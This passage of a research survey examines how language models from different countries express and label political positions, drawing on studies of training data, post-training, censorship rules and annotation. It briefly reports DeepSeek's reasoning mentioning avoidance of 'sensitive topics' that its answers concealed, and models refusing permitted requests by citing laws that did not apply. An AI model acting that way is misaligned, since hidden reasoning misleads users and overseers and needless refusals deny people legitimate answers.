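The models in the published studies are now obsolete, so the researchers repeated several of the tests for a companion website. *Model Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and every one was more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also persists. Its result for DeepSeek V4 Pro is less certain than the others because the researchers excluded refusals, and that model refused 33.6% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

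*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models also complete more of the state media phrases from memory. Some of the increase may come from changes in the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commentary, let them write up to four times as much, and counted a match anywhere in the reply, so longer replies had more chances to match.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer won only 59% of the comparisons about China. Since this model favours China in both languages, *Cross-Model Audit* compares models with one another in the same language instead. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. Each competitor has a strength s, and the probability that A beats B is:

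P(A beats B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China is about 40 times the average, which implies that the judges would find its answer more favourable to China than an average model's about 98% of the time (40 ÷ 41). The query language cannot explain this difference between developers. But DeepSeek was the only Chinese company in the comparison, and one of the two judges was a DeepSeek model.

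### When language and origin effects share a source

Asking every model in the same language removes the effect of the question's language, but not the effect of the languages in the training data. Suppose an American and a Chinese company use identical post-training, but Chinese text makes up 5% of the American company's data and 40% of the Chinese company's (the figures are invented). Both models could become more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, which would look like an effect of the question's language. The Chinese company's model could also be more favourable to China than the American model when both are asked in English, since Chinese articles changed Llama's English answers too. This difference would look like an effect of the developer's politics, even though nobody at the company had tried to influence the model's views.

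The same source could explain why Huang and colleagues found Chinese official phrasing in an OpenAI model's answers in simplified Chinese but almost none in English. It probably does not explain every difference between models. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in Chinese, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, even though GPT-4o had also memorised state media phrases. DeepSeek may have been trained on much more of this text, or its post-training may have been different.

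### The political lean of English training data

Waight and colleagues looked for one government's text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Ceron and colleagues, examines how left-wing or right-wing training data are in general. They sampled the published training data of OLMo 3 and Pythia, from the United States, and Falcon 2, from the United Arab Emirates. They used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

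On average, 5.4% of documents in the pretraining data leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones. The two post-training datasets, both for OLMo, contained less political material (about 2.5%), but left-leaning documents were 4.46 and 6.28 times as common as right-leaning ones.

The researchers also scored each dataset on eight issues, such as welfare, migration and law and order:

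stance = (supporting documents - opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 70 documents support a larger welfare state and 30 oppose it, the score is 0.4. To measure the models' stances on the same issues, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. They also used negated and reversed versions of the statements, which reduces the effect of a model's tendency to agree with whatever a statement says. The correlation between the models' scores and those of their training data averaged 0.88. The correlation was lowest for Pythia, at 0.66, and was not statistically significant.

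These correlations cannot show that any model took its stances from its own training data. Each is based on only eight pairs of scores. The four pretraining datasets also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match its competitors' data almost as well as its own. The study also covers only English text.

The similarity between the datasets may be the more useful result, because it could help explain why models from different countries give such similar answers on taxes, welfare and abortion. A developer in Abu Dhabi and two in the United States collected different documents, but all three relied mainly on English web pages, so the documents had much the same political lean. What a developer finds online about China's leaders, however, depends heavily on the language of the pages it collects.

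### Comparing models before and after post-training

Some developers release both a base model and the version tuned for conversation, and comparing the two shows what changed in post-training. Bladon did this for seven pairs of small models, four of them Chinese, using invented disputes between real countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the incursion was deliberate. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably. Bladon swapped the countries' roles and also asked which one acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first country or the victim would cancel out.

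The score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the model sides with China. A score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. These are the results for the Chinese models in English:

| Model | Developer | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | -0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | -0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | -1.47 | -0.10 |
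| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | -0.47 | -0.72 |

Qwen went from almost neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Baichuan and GLM also moved in China's favour but ended near neutral, and Yi moved slightly against China. GLM's base model behaved so unlike the others that Bladon suspects it had already received some post-training. The three Western models, from Meta, Google and Mistral, all moved against China.

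Bladon concludes that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, and counts six of the seven models as moving towards their developer's side. If each model were equally likely to move either way, six or more would move towards that side about 6% of the time, so the pattern could be chance. "Their developer's side" is also a loose description, because for Western models it means only moving against China. In English, the tuned Mistral model was clearly unfavourable to France, its developer's country, and it favoured France only when asked in French.

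The result for Qwen is much stronger than the overall pattern. Its preference for China persisted when the wording changed, and an instruction to be neutral only about halved it. The tuned model favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland. But when Bladon let it explain its reasoning before choosing, the score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices were split almost evenly. The forced-choice test therefore overstates how often Qwen would take China's side in a written answer.

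The scenarios left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, the topics on which Chinese developers have the most reason to intervene. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) partly fills this gap by comparing the internal activity of Qwen's base and tuned versions. The two versions differed more on politically sensitive Chinese topics than on any other group, which was not true of a similar pair of Llama 2 models. The researchers do not call the change deliberate, because post-training for another purpose could have caused it.

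The experiments by Waight and colleagues and by Bladon are compatible, although Bladon's title, *It's the humans, not the data*, seems to contradict Waight and colleagues. Waight and colleagues varied the pretraining text and kept post-training the same. Bladon compared models before and after post-training, with no change to their pretraining. Each experiment shows that one stage can matter, but neither measures which matters more. A base model may have absorbed a view of China that does not appear when it has to pick between A and B, and Bladon accepts that post-training may sometimes reveal such a view rather than create it.

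### Post-training and domestic politics

Post-training seems to move models from different countries in the same direction on American domestic politics. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put questions from a large American election survey to base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 from the United States, Falcon 3 from the United Arab Emirates and Qwen 2.5 from China. They placed the answers on a scale from -5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican). The base models were mostly near the centre, while the tuned versions were all close to the average strong Democrat. Qwen moved furthest, by 3.4 points on the 2022 questions and 3.0 on the 2024 ones.

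Both this study and Bladon's used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The same post-training that made it favour China in international disputes also moved it towards the American Democrats, so Alibaba did more than shift the model towards Chinese views. Models from different developers may share this leftward shift because their post-training data is similar. OLMo's post-training data was more one-sided than any of the pretraining data that Ceron and colleagues examined, but most other developers keep theirs secret.

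Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, think that pretraining largely established OLMo's stances, because the base model's stances already correlated with its training data at 0.91 or more, compared with 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. However, correlation ignores the size of the scores. If a tuned model's score on every issue were five times the base model's, both would have the same correlation with the data. Pretraining could therefore set the direction of a model's stances while post-training makes them stronger or more consistent.

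Post-training can also teach a model not to take sides in ordinary writing. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the tuned model described the proposal neutrally. Tam suggests that the left lean other studies have found may come from questionnaires that do not allow a balanced answer.

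Although the tuned model declined to express a political stance, its internal activity still contained the information needed to identify other people's. Using only that activity, Tam could separate tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats with an AUC of 0.935, meaning that a randomly chosen Republican tweet would score as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

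### Chinese and American rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Other articles require developers to obtain training data lawfully, write clear rules for data labellers, and correct a model that produces illegal content, for example by training it further. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to that public.

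The American rule is much narrower, covering only the language models that federal agencies buy. President Trump issued it in July 2025 as an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology they should not favour. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company can sell a different version to other customers, although maintaining two versions costs money.

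To show that either rule changed a model, researchers would need to compare otherwise identical versions from before and after the rule, or for regulated and unregulated markets. The evidence on Chinese models is less direct. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that of eight models that answered politically sensitive questions about China factually in English, six refused or steered the answer in Chinese. One of the six, the Chinese model GLM-Z1, answered all 32 questions in English, including questions about the Tiananmen massacre, but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong in Chinese. A developer that wanted to satisfy Chinese regulators without losing foreign users might build a model like this. The same behaviour could arise if the post-training data contained such refusals only in Chinese.

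Bladon's results suggest that the measures do not produce a uniform stance. The four Chinese companies released their models after the measures took effect, yet the models' positions ranged from strongly for China to somewhat against it. This is not very surprising, since the measures do not specify whom a model should blame for an incident in another country's airspace.

Aldahoul and colleagues' results show no sign of a general move to the right after the American order. The current version of their study places all 41 models on the Democratic side of the survey scale, including American models released after the order. Two of these, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were among the most conservative, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 was among the most liberal. The researchers tested publicly available models, so versions for federal agencies could differ.

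National rules can also affect models developed in countries where those rules do not apply. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the reasons given in some refusals from the Oversight Board's tests. One refusal by Llama 4 Maverick mentioned that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Nearly all refusals by Google's Gemini 3 Pro about Thailand and Cambodia cited criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. The researchers had sent the requests from Australia, where those laws do not apply. This caution may come from training text about the laws or from company guidelines on respecting them.

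### Filters and hosting

Users of the same model can get different answers depending on who runs it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that monitor conversations with its R1 model and interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan. These filters are separate from the model, so a downloaded copy runs without them. The copy still has any political tendencies the model acquired in training, although other developers have reduced its refusals by training it further on factual answers.

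*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two hosted versions of DeepSeek-R1 with a group of mostly Western models. On 100 sensitive questions about China, one version differed significantly from the group, but the version hosted by Amazon did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither did. The study does not establish why the two versions differed from each other. The cause could be filters, hidden instructions or changes to the model itself. A researcher who reports only that "DeepSeek-R1" labelled a set of speeches has therefore left out the host and exact version, which could affect the results.

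## Whether models from different countries judge the same statement alike

Two models writing about the same subject produce different texts. If researchers give both the same finished text, only their judgements can differ. Researchers have asked models whether they agree with a text, which of two rival accounts is correct, whether an article is biased, and whether it leans left or right. A model still takes a stance when it agrees with a text or prefers one account, whereas it only labels the text when it judges bias or left-right lean.

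### Four models rate 4,800 statements

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, DeepSeek's R1 and the French company Mistral's large model. They prompted each model for "what you think is the right position to hold" on 24 subjects, including lockdowns, climate policy, healthcare and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model wrote 50 short statements per subject, for a total of 4,800 across the four models.

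All four models then rated every statement under ten conditions, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and briefly explained each rating. In the "blind" condition, the instruction named no author. In the other nine, it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. Most of these attributions were false. The experiment produced 192,000 ratings (4,800 statements × 10 conditions × 4 models).

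The preprint *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* reports that average ratings in the blind condition exceeded 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. These ratings measure how much the models agreed with the texts, although Germani and Spitale describe them as high agreement between models. Averages this high do limit how far apart two models' ratings can be. If both average 95%, their ratings of the same statement can differ by at most 10 percentage points on average. Krippendorff's alpha could still be close to zero, which can happen whenever nearly all the ratings are alike.

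Taiwan was the main exception. DeepSeek rated Grok's statements on Taiwan 56% on average, compared with 92% for its own, 87% for Mistral's and 83% for o3-mini's. Some of Grok's statements supported Taiwan's independence. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's article about the study, states that agreement was over 90% "across all topics", which the Taiwan results contradict.

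### Whether high ratings show a shared outlook

Germani and Spitale conclude that the models converge on widely acceptable positions and do not reflect their developers' ideologies. Some of their evidence supports this, such as the models' preferences on healthcare, which did not divide by the developer's country. Sample statements from Grok and Mistral favoured a single public fund that pays for everyone's care, DeepSeek's favoured several regulated insurers, as in Germany, and o3-mini's favoured a mix of public funding and private provision.

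The healthcare results also show a weakness in the method. Every model gave every other model's healthcare statements an average rating above 85%, although the statements favoured rival systems. A model that strongly agrees with both a single public fund and competing insurers may be responding to what the statements share, such as a commitment to universal access, so a rating of 90% is weak evidence that two models favour the same policy. A tendency to agree with any statement could also have raised the ratings, because the experiment had no reversed statements.

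The statements may have been too mild to divide the models. The same four models wrote all of them when asked for the right position in one concise paragraph. Speeches by politicians from opposing parties or governments would be a harder test.

Averaging over 24 subjects also hides much of the disagreement on Taiwan. A gap of 35 points on that subject alone would lower DeepSeek's overall average for Grok by only about 1.5 points (35 ÷ 24).

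The instructions were in English, and Chinese and American models often differ more when researchers ask in Chinese. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), DeepSeek and four Western models rated how morally acceptable the same scenarios were. DeepSeek differed most from the others when the scenarios were in Mandarin and about institutions, such as ones involving corruption. The effect size was 0.158, which would mean, if no ratings were tied, that DeepSeek's rating was stricter in about 58% of random pairings with a Western model's. The researchers attribute the difference to content moderation, but the analysis was exploratory and other differences between the models could explain it.

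Germani and Spitale draw a broader conclusion than the ratings in their experiment support. When asked in English, the four models mostly accept one another's moderate statements, but DeepSeek often objects to the ones Grok wrote about Taiwan.

Even that objection does not show that DeepSeek would mislabel the statements. When told that it had written one of Grok's pro-independence statements, DeepSeek rated it 0 and gave the reason that the statement contradicted the One-China policy. It had to identify the statement's position to give that reason.

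### How an author's nationality changes the rating

A source cue is information about who wrote a text. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's average rating by 6.2 percentage points compared with the blind condition. The effect was larger on international relations, which covered Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza:

| Model | Developer's country | Change in rating with a Chinese author |
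|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | China | -24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | United States | -14.2 points |
| Mistral Large | France | -4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | United States | -2.6 points |

DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the stated author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". The explanation in its output was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Its rating also fell from 95% to 15% for a pro-Ukrainian statement and from 95% to 20% for a defence of press freedom. Germani and Spitale chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so the averages in the table are a better guide to its usual size.

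Germani and Spitale call the pattern an anti-Chinese bias, but they suggest that it comes from an assumption that people share their government's position, rather than from hostility. The models would then give a statement a lower score when it does not fit that position. Grok's ratings of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare support this explanation. It gave the statement 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA", because the proposal did not match the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek even rated statements slightly higher when they came from a Chinese author.

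If this explanation is right, "anti-Chinese bias" is a misleading name for DeepSeek's behaviour on Taiwan. The model penalised a supposed Chinese author for departing from the Chinese government's position, which is poor evidence that it is free of that government's influence. In its recorded reasoning, the model also weighed the quality of the argument against the official position. Similarly, when Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi Jinping, its reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, although its final answers did not mention this.

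The source cue also affected DeepSeek about nine times as much as it affected o3-mini. Four models are too few to attribute this difference to the developers' countries, and Grok's large drop shows that American models can react strongly too.

Including a speaker's name or nationality in an instruction could trigger this effect. UZH suggests asking the same question with and without the source, or checking the results with another model.

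### Party names in Austrian manifestos

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested whether naming a party changes how language models label political statements. They used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, which ten people had labelled in an earlier experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer. Two OpenAI models and two Meta Llama models labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Each statement appeared once without a party name and once with each of four party names, as in "We [Greens] stand for a modern and objective immigration policy."

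Naming the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the Social Democrats raised it by 6.7. Naming the far-right Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9 points. The same statement would therefore be about 30 points more likely to be labeled "positive" if it came from the Greens than if it came from the Freedom Party.

The human coders had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party, but the models also reacted to the two parties nearer the centre. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders also depended on the party named, with an alpha of 0.68 for statements attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 for the Freedom Party.

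Knowing the speaker's party sometimes helps a reader interpret an ambiguous statement. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", for example, could be an offer of help or a threat. But a researcher who wants to know whether two parties speak differently about immigration needs the model's judgments to depend only on what each party says.

The effect also depended on the subject. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, most on less divisive issues, and the party names had no consistent effect. The models seem to rely on party names mainly when a party has a well-known position. All four models were American, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Chinese or French model would react the same way. A model that knew less about Austrian politics might react less.

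### Evidence from hate speech and misinformation

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park, Liu and Tsvetkov showed that a model's political lean can affect how it labels text. They further pretrained copies of the same model on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media, then trained each copy to detect hate speech and misinformation. The left-leaning copies were better at detecting hate speech against groups such as Black and LGBTQ people, and the right-leaning copies were better at detecting it against white people and men. Each group was also better at detecting misinformation from media with the opposite lean.

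Because the copies started out identical, the difference in political text must have caused the difference in labels. No comparison of commercial models from different countries offers such clear evidence of a cause. However, the models were small and needed training for each task, while current models can follow a written definition instead. The experiment also did not test ideology labels or compare countries.

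Current models can still apply a definition of hate speech unevenly. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compared labels for sentences that were identical except for the group they named. DeepSeek labelled a sentence expressing disdain for transgender people as hate speech, but not the same sentence about women, and its explanation was that the sentence about women did not target a protected characteristic. It missed hate speech against women in 16 sentence templates, and in nine of them its explanation conflicted in this way with its explanation for another group. This unevenness may not be specific to Chinese models, since Feng and colleagues produced uneven labels in an American model by changing its training text.

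*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that the choice of model and an assigned personality type both changed hate-speech labels. The French model Ministral 8B often disagreed with the human label on 70% or more of the texts in one collection. Such frequent disagreement more likely reflects a small model's difficulty with the task than its French origin.

### Models from several countries label the same political texts

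Few studies seem to have compared how models from different countries label the same political texts, and those usually include only one or two Chinese models.

The closest to a test of ideology labelling is by Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*. Nine models labelled 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right. Six of the models were American, two were Chinese (DeepSeek and Qwen) and one was French. The researchers compared the models' labels with reference labels from AllSides, which rates the political lean of American news. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in much the same way as alpha:

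kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) ÷ (1 - chance agreement)

The sample had equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, so chance agreement was one third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, matching the reference on 48.0% of articles, which gives a kappa of (0.480 - 0.333) ÷ 0.667 = 0.22. Qwen matched 39.6% (a kappa of 0.09), DeepSeek 37.3% (0.06) and the French model Ministral 33.5% (0.00).

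The American commercial models also tended to agree with one another, while DeepSeek agreed with them less. This could be a national difference, particularly since the articles were about American politics. But Meta's small Llama model did not agree closely with the American commercial models either, so models from the same country do not always label articles alike. All the commercial models overused "centre", and the two most accurate, Claude and GPT-5, used "left" and "right" more than the others. The models may therefore differ in how much evidence it takes for them to label an article "left" or "right".

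A similar difference appears in Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*. They had four models judge articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. Each model rated every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The models differed greatly in how often they called an article neutral:

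| Judge model | Developer's country | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | United States | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 84.1% | 89.7% |

All four judges gave the same rating to 24% of the articles, although adjacent ratings were common. Alpha, a measure of overall agreement, was 0.403. Agreement between models did not follow their countries of origin. Vlahos and colleagues compared pairs of models using a version of kappa that gives more weight to larger disagreements. Kappa was between 0.520 and 0.621 for Grok paired with each of the other models, and 0.363 for Claude and DeepSeek.

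The judges agreed much more on the comparison between the two encyclopedias. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. Models that disagree about how many texts are biased can therefore still agree about which group is more biased.

However, this does not show that the judges treated all ideologies alike. Vlahos and colleagues' statistical model allowed for some judges giving more favourable ratings overall than others, but not for a judge being, for example, especially sensitive to bias in favour of socialists. The study also had no human ratings of the same articles, so it cannot show whether Claude found too much bias or DeepSeek too little.

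Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, asked four models to judge rival national accounts of 109 historical events. For each event, the models read a neutral description and two countries' accounts, without being told which country each account represented. They could choose either account, call both equally correct, or call both incorrect or misleading. These were the choices for 14 events involving the United States and China, each tested three times:

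| Model | Developer's country | American account | Chinese account | Both correct | Both incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GigaChat-Max | Russia | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 31.0% | 21.4% | 38.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 28.6% | 23.8% | 42.9% | 4.8% |

The Chinese and Russian models did not favour their own side. Qwen chose the American account more often than the Chinese one, and GigaChat preferred the American account to the Soviet one in 64% of its answers about those two countries. The two American models differed more from each other than Qwen and Llama did. Fourteen events are too few to measure national differences precisely. Choosing which account is correct is also closer to expressing a stance than to labelling a statement.

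Salnikov and colleagues also found that source cues strongly affected the models' answers. When they labeled each account with the country it represented, GigaChat chose the American account 14% of the time, down from 71%, and called both accounts correct 62% of the time. When they swapped the country names, so that the American account appeared as the Chinese one, Llama called both accounts incorrect or misleading 76% of the time and Qwen 67%. That answer is reasonable, since an account attributed to the wrong country is misleading, though the researchers suggest that the models were confused.

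*Beyond the Link* (Martinez-Serra, De La Fuente and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from the United States, China and France on a simpler task, deciding whether news articles from five Western countries were political. When given the full text, the American models Gemma and GPT-4o and the French model Mistral agreed best with human coders. Meta's Llama, also American, agreed least and called too many articles political. It was one of the oldest and smallest models tested, which probably explains its result better than its country does. The researchers found no clear group of models that consistently agreed with one another.

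### Texts that also divide human coders

Two models may also disagree about a text because its meaning is unclear. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this with 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. For each study they wrote a codebook, a set of written rules for assigning labels. The tasks included deciding whether a text discussed taxes or gun control, or used moral rhetoric. The three researchers and 13 language models each labelled every text independently, using the same codebooks.

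In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more with one another, their average alpha was 0.61. The 12 models other than Mistral 7B, the oldest, had alphas between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. In the other seven studies, the humans' alpha was 0.28, and the same 12 models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. These models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, which the researchers call "observational equivalence".

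The models also disagreed about the same texts as the people did. To test this, the researchers set one coder aside and checked whether the other two agreed. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the coder who was set aside about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they did not.

To measure disagreement among the models, the researchers used Gini impurity:

Gini = 2p(1 - p)

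The measure of disagreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable studies, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the humans were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. If two of 13 models dissent, the value is 0.26, so most of the models usually agreed even on texts that divided the humans.

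*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for political positions, with agreement between models at an alpha of 0.578 on arguments in its confident group and -0.048, no better than chance, on ambiguous ones. A study's mix of clear and ambiguous texts can therefore affect how much the models appear to differ.

Ten of the 13 models that Nakamura and colleagues tested were American, two were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and one was French. Both Qwen models agreed with the human coders about as well as most of the American models did. This is only mild evidence against a general national difference in labelling, because both Qwen models date from 2024 and most of the concepts had little to do with China. The concept "Western dysfunction" probably comes closest to the subjects that divide Chinese and American models.

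Clearer rules can reduce the disagreement. When the researchers rewrote one codebook with more explicit definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models scored between 0.54 and 0.64. But Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen model did worse with the longer instructions, which may be hard for weaker models to apply.

### Bounds for ambiguous texts

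Some texts remain ambiguous under any codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range that covers every way of labelling them. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 1,000 speeches are right-wing. Of these, 880 are clear, including 440 that are right-wing, and 120 are ambiguous. The lower bound counts none of the ambiguous speeches as right-wing, and the upper bound counts all of them:

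lower bound = 440 ÷ 1,000 = 44%

upper bound = (440 + 120) ÷ 1,000 = 56%

Reading all 1,000 speeches to find the ambiguous ones would defeat the purpose of using a model. Instead, the researcher has several models label everything and flags the speeches on which they disagree. The researcher then reads a random sample to see how often the flags are wrong, and corrects the total:

estimated ambiguous texts = flagged texts + (all texts ÷ sample size) × (ambiguous texts in sample - flagged texts in sample)

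If 80 speeches are flagged because the models disagree about them, and a random sample of 100 contains 12 ambiguous speeches but only eight flagged ones, the estimated number of ambiguous speeches is 80 + 10 × (12 - 8) = 120. Nakamura and colleagues recommend treating doubtful cases as ambiguous, because missing an ambiguous text can make the range too narrow, while including a clear one only makes it wider than necessary.

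In their basic form, the bounds assume that the labels on clear texts are correct, so they do not cover an error that every model makes. Using models from different countries does not guarantee protection against such errors. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found that the errors of two American models and Alibaba's Qwen were correlated, so combining their answers could still give biased estimates.

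The choice of models also affects which disagreements stand out. If only the two Qwen models disagreed with the rest of Nakamura and colleagues' group of 13, Gini impurity would be 0.26. In a group with equal numbers of Chinese and American models, a complete split by country would give the maximum of 0.5. Researchers who want to detect national differences with this measure need similar numbers of models from each country.

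## How well models place parties and code political texts from other countries

Researchers also check models against human codes, expert surveys, votes or a politician's known party, because an American and a Chinese model could agree with each other and both be wrong about Polish or Lebanese politics. The first large tests, published in 2024 and 2025, mostly used American models and gave encouraging results.

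### Scoring texts and averaging

In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2024) gave models one short text at a time and asked where it stood on a scale, such as 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). A model could answer "NA" if the text had no political content. The score for a longer document was the average of its sentence scores, leaving out any "NA" answers. For example, a manifesto with four sentences scored 20, 40, 60 and "NA" would score 40.

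They ran four tests, each with its own benchmark:

- 899 tweets by members of the US Congress, which online participants had rated
- 98 US senators, whose votes in the Senate gave an independent measure of their positions
- 18 British party manifestos, which political scientists had coded sentence by sentence
- 36 speeches in ten languages from a European Parliament debate on state subsidies, which online workers had rated in translation

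The best models' results correlated with these benchmarks at above 0.9. Memorisation cannot explain GPT-4's result on the tweets, because politicians posted them after its training data ended.

The European Parliament test matters most for comparing countries, and GPT-4o did best on it. The largest models from Meta, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere also did well, but the main comparison included no Chinese model. The test was small, with fewer than four speeches per language on average, all about one proposal. A model's scores can also be consistently wrong despite a high correlation. If a model placed every speech ten points too far towards subsidies, the correlation would not change. If it did so only for Polish speeches, the correlation might barely fall, but a comparison of Polish and German speakers would be wrong. Le Mens and Gallego found that some models did better in some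 languages than in others, and warned that such differences could distort later analyses.

### Guessing a politician's party

*Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could identify a politician's party from a tweet. The politician's party is known, so the test doesn't rely on human coders, who may be wrong. The tweets came from politicians in the two largest parties in each of 11 countries, who posted them in the two months before an election. GPT-4 read each tweet in its original language and guessed which of the two parties its author belonged to, so random guessing would be right half the time.

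In the United States, GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the combined judgment of three political scientists. It was less accurate in every other country studied, and least accurate in Sweden. Törnberg attributes this to parties in multi-party systems often sounding alike, and to Swedish politicians tweeting mostly about personal matters. Conventional classifiers trained on tweets from each country also did worse outside the United States, which suggests that the task was harder there.

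Language does not fully explain the pattern either, because GPT-4 did better in Turkey and Poland than in the United Kingdom. The two largest parties in Turkey and Poland may have been easier to tell apart. The test also measured party recognition rather than ideology, and a model could identify every Polish politician's party and still place those parties wrongly on a left-right scale.

Researchers have since used single models to label very large international collections of tweets. Hartman and Törnberg (2025), in *Who Attacks, and Why?*, found that language models identified negative campaigning about as well as native-speaking coders in ten languages, and then labelled 18 million tweets from 19 countries. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to label incivility in about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament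 in 26 countries. Their main findings held when they replaced GPT-4.1 with XLM-RoBERTa, an older open model calibrated on human-coded tweets. But XLM-RoBERTa also comes from an American company, Meta, so this check provides little evidence about whether the developer's country affects the labels. Insults and attacks are probably also easier to recognise across countries than a right-wing position, because their meaning depends less on the national party system.

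### Ranking European parties by name

In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-3.5 places European parties from left to right. They gave the model the names and countries of two parties and asked which was more right-wing. They repeated this seven times for every possible pair of parties competing around the same European Parliament election, kept the most common answer, and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the results into a ranking for each election from 1979 to 2019.

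The ranking matched the Chapel Hill experts' scores best (a correlation of 0.78 for 2009), voters' views of the parties slightly less well, and scores based on manifestos least well. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that the model captures a party's reputation more than its written policies. Experts also rely partly on reputation, so the model and the experts may make some of the same mistakes.

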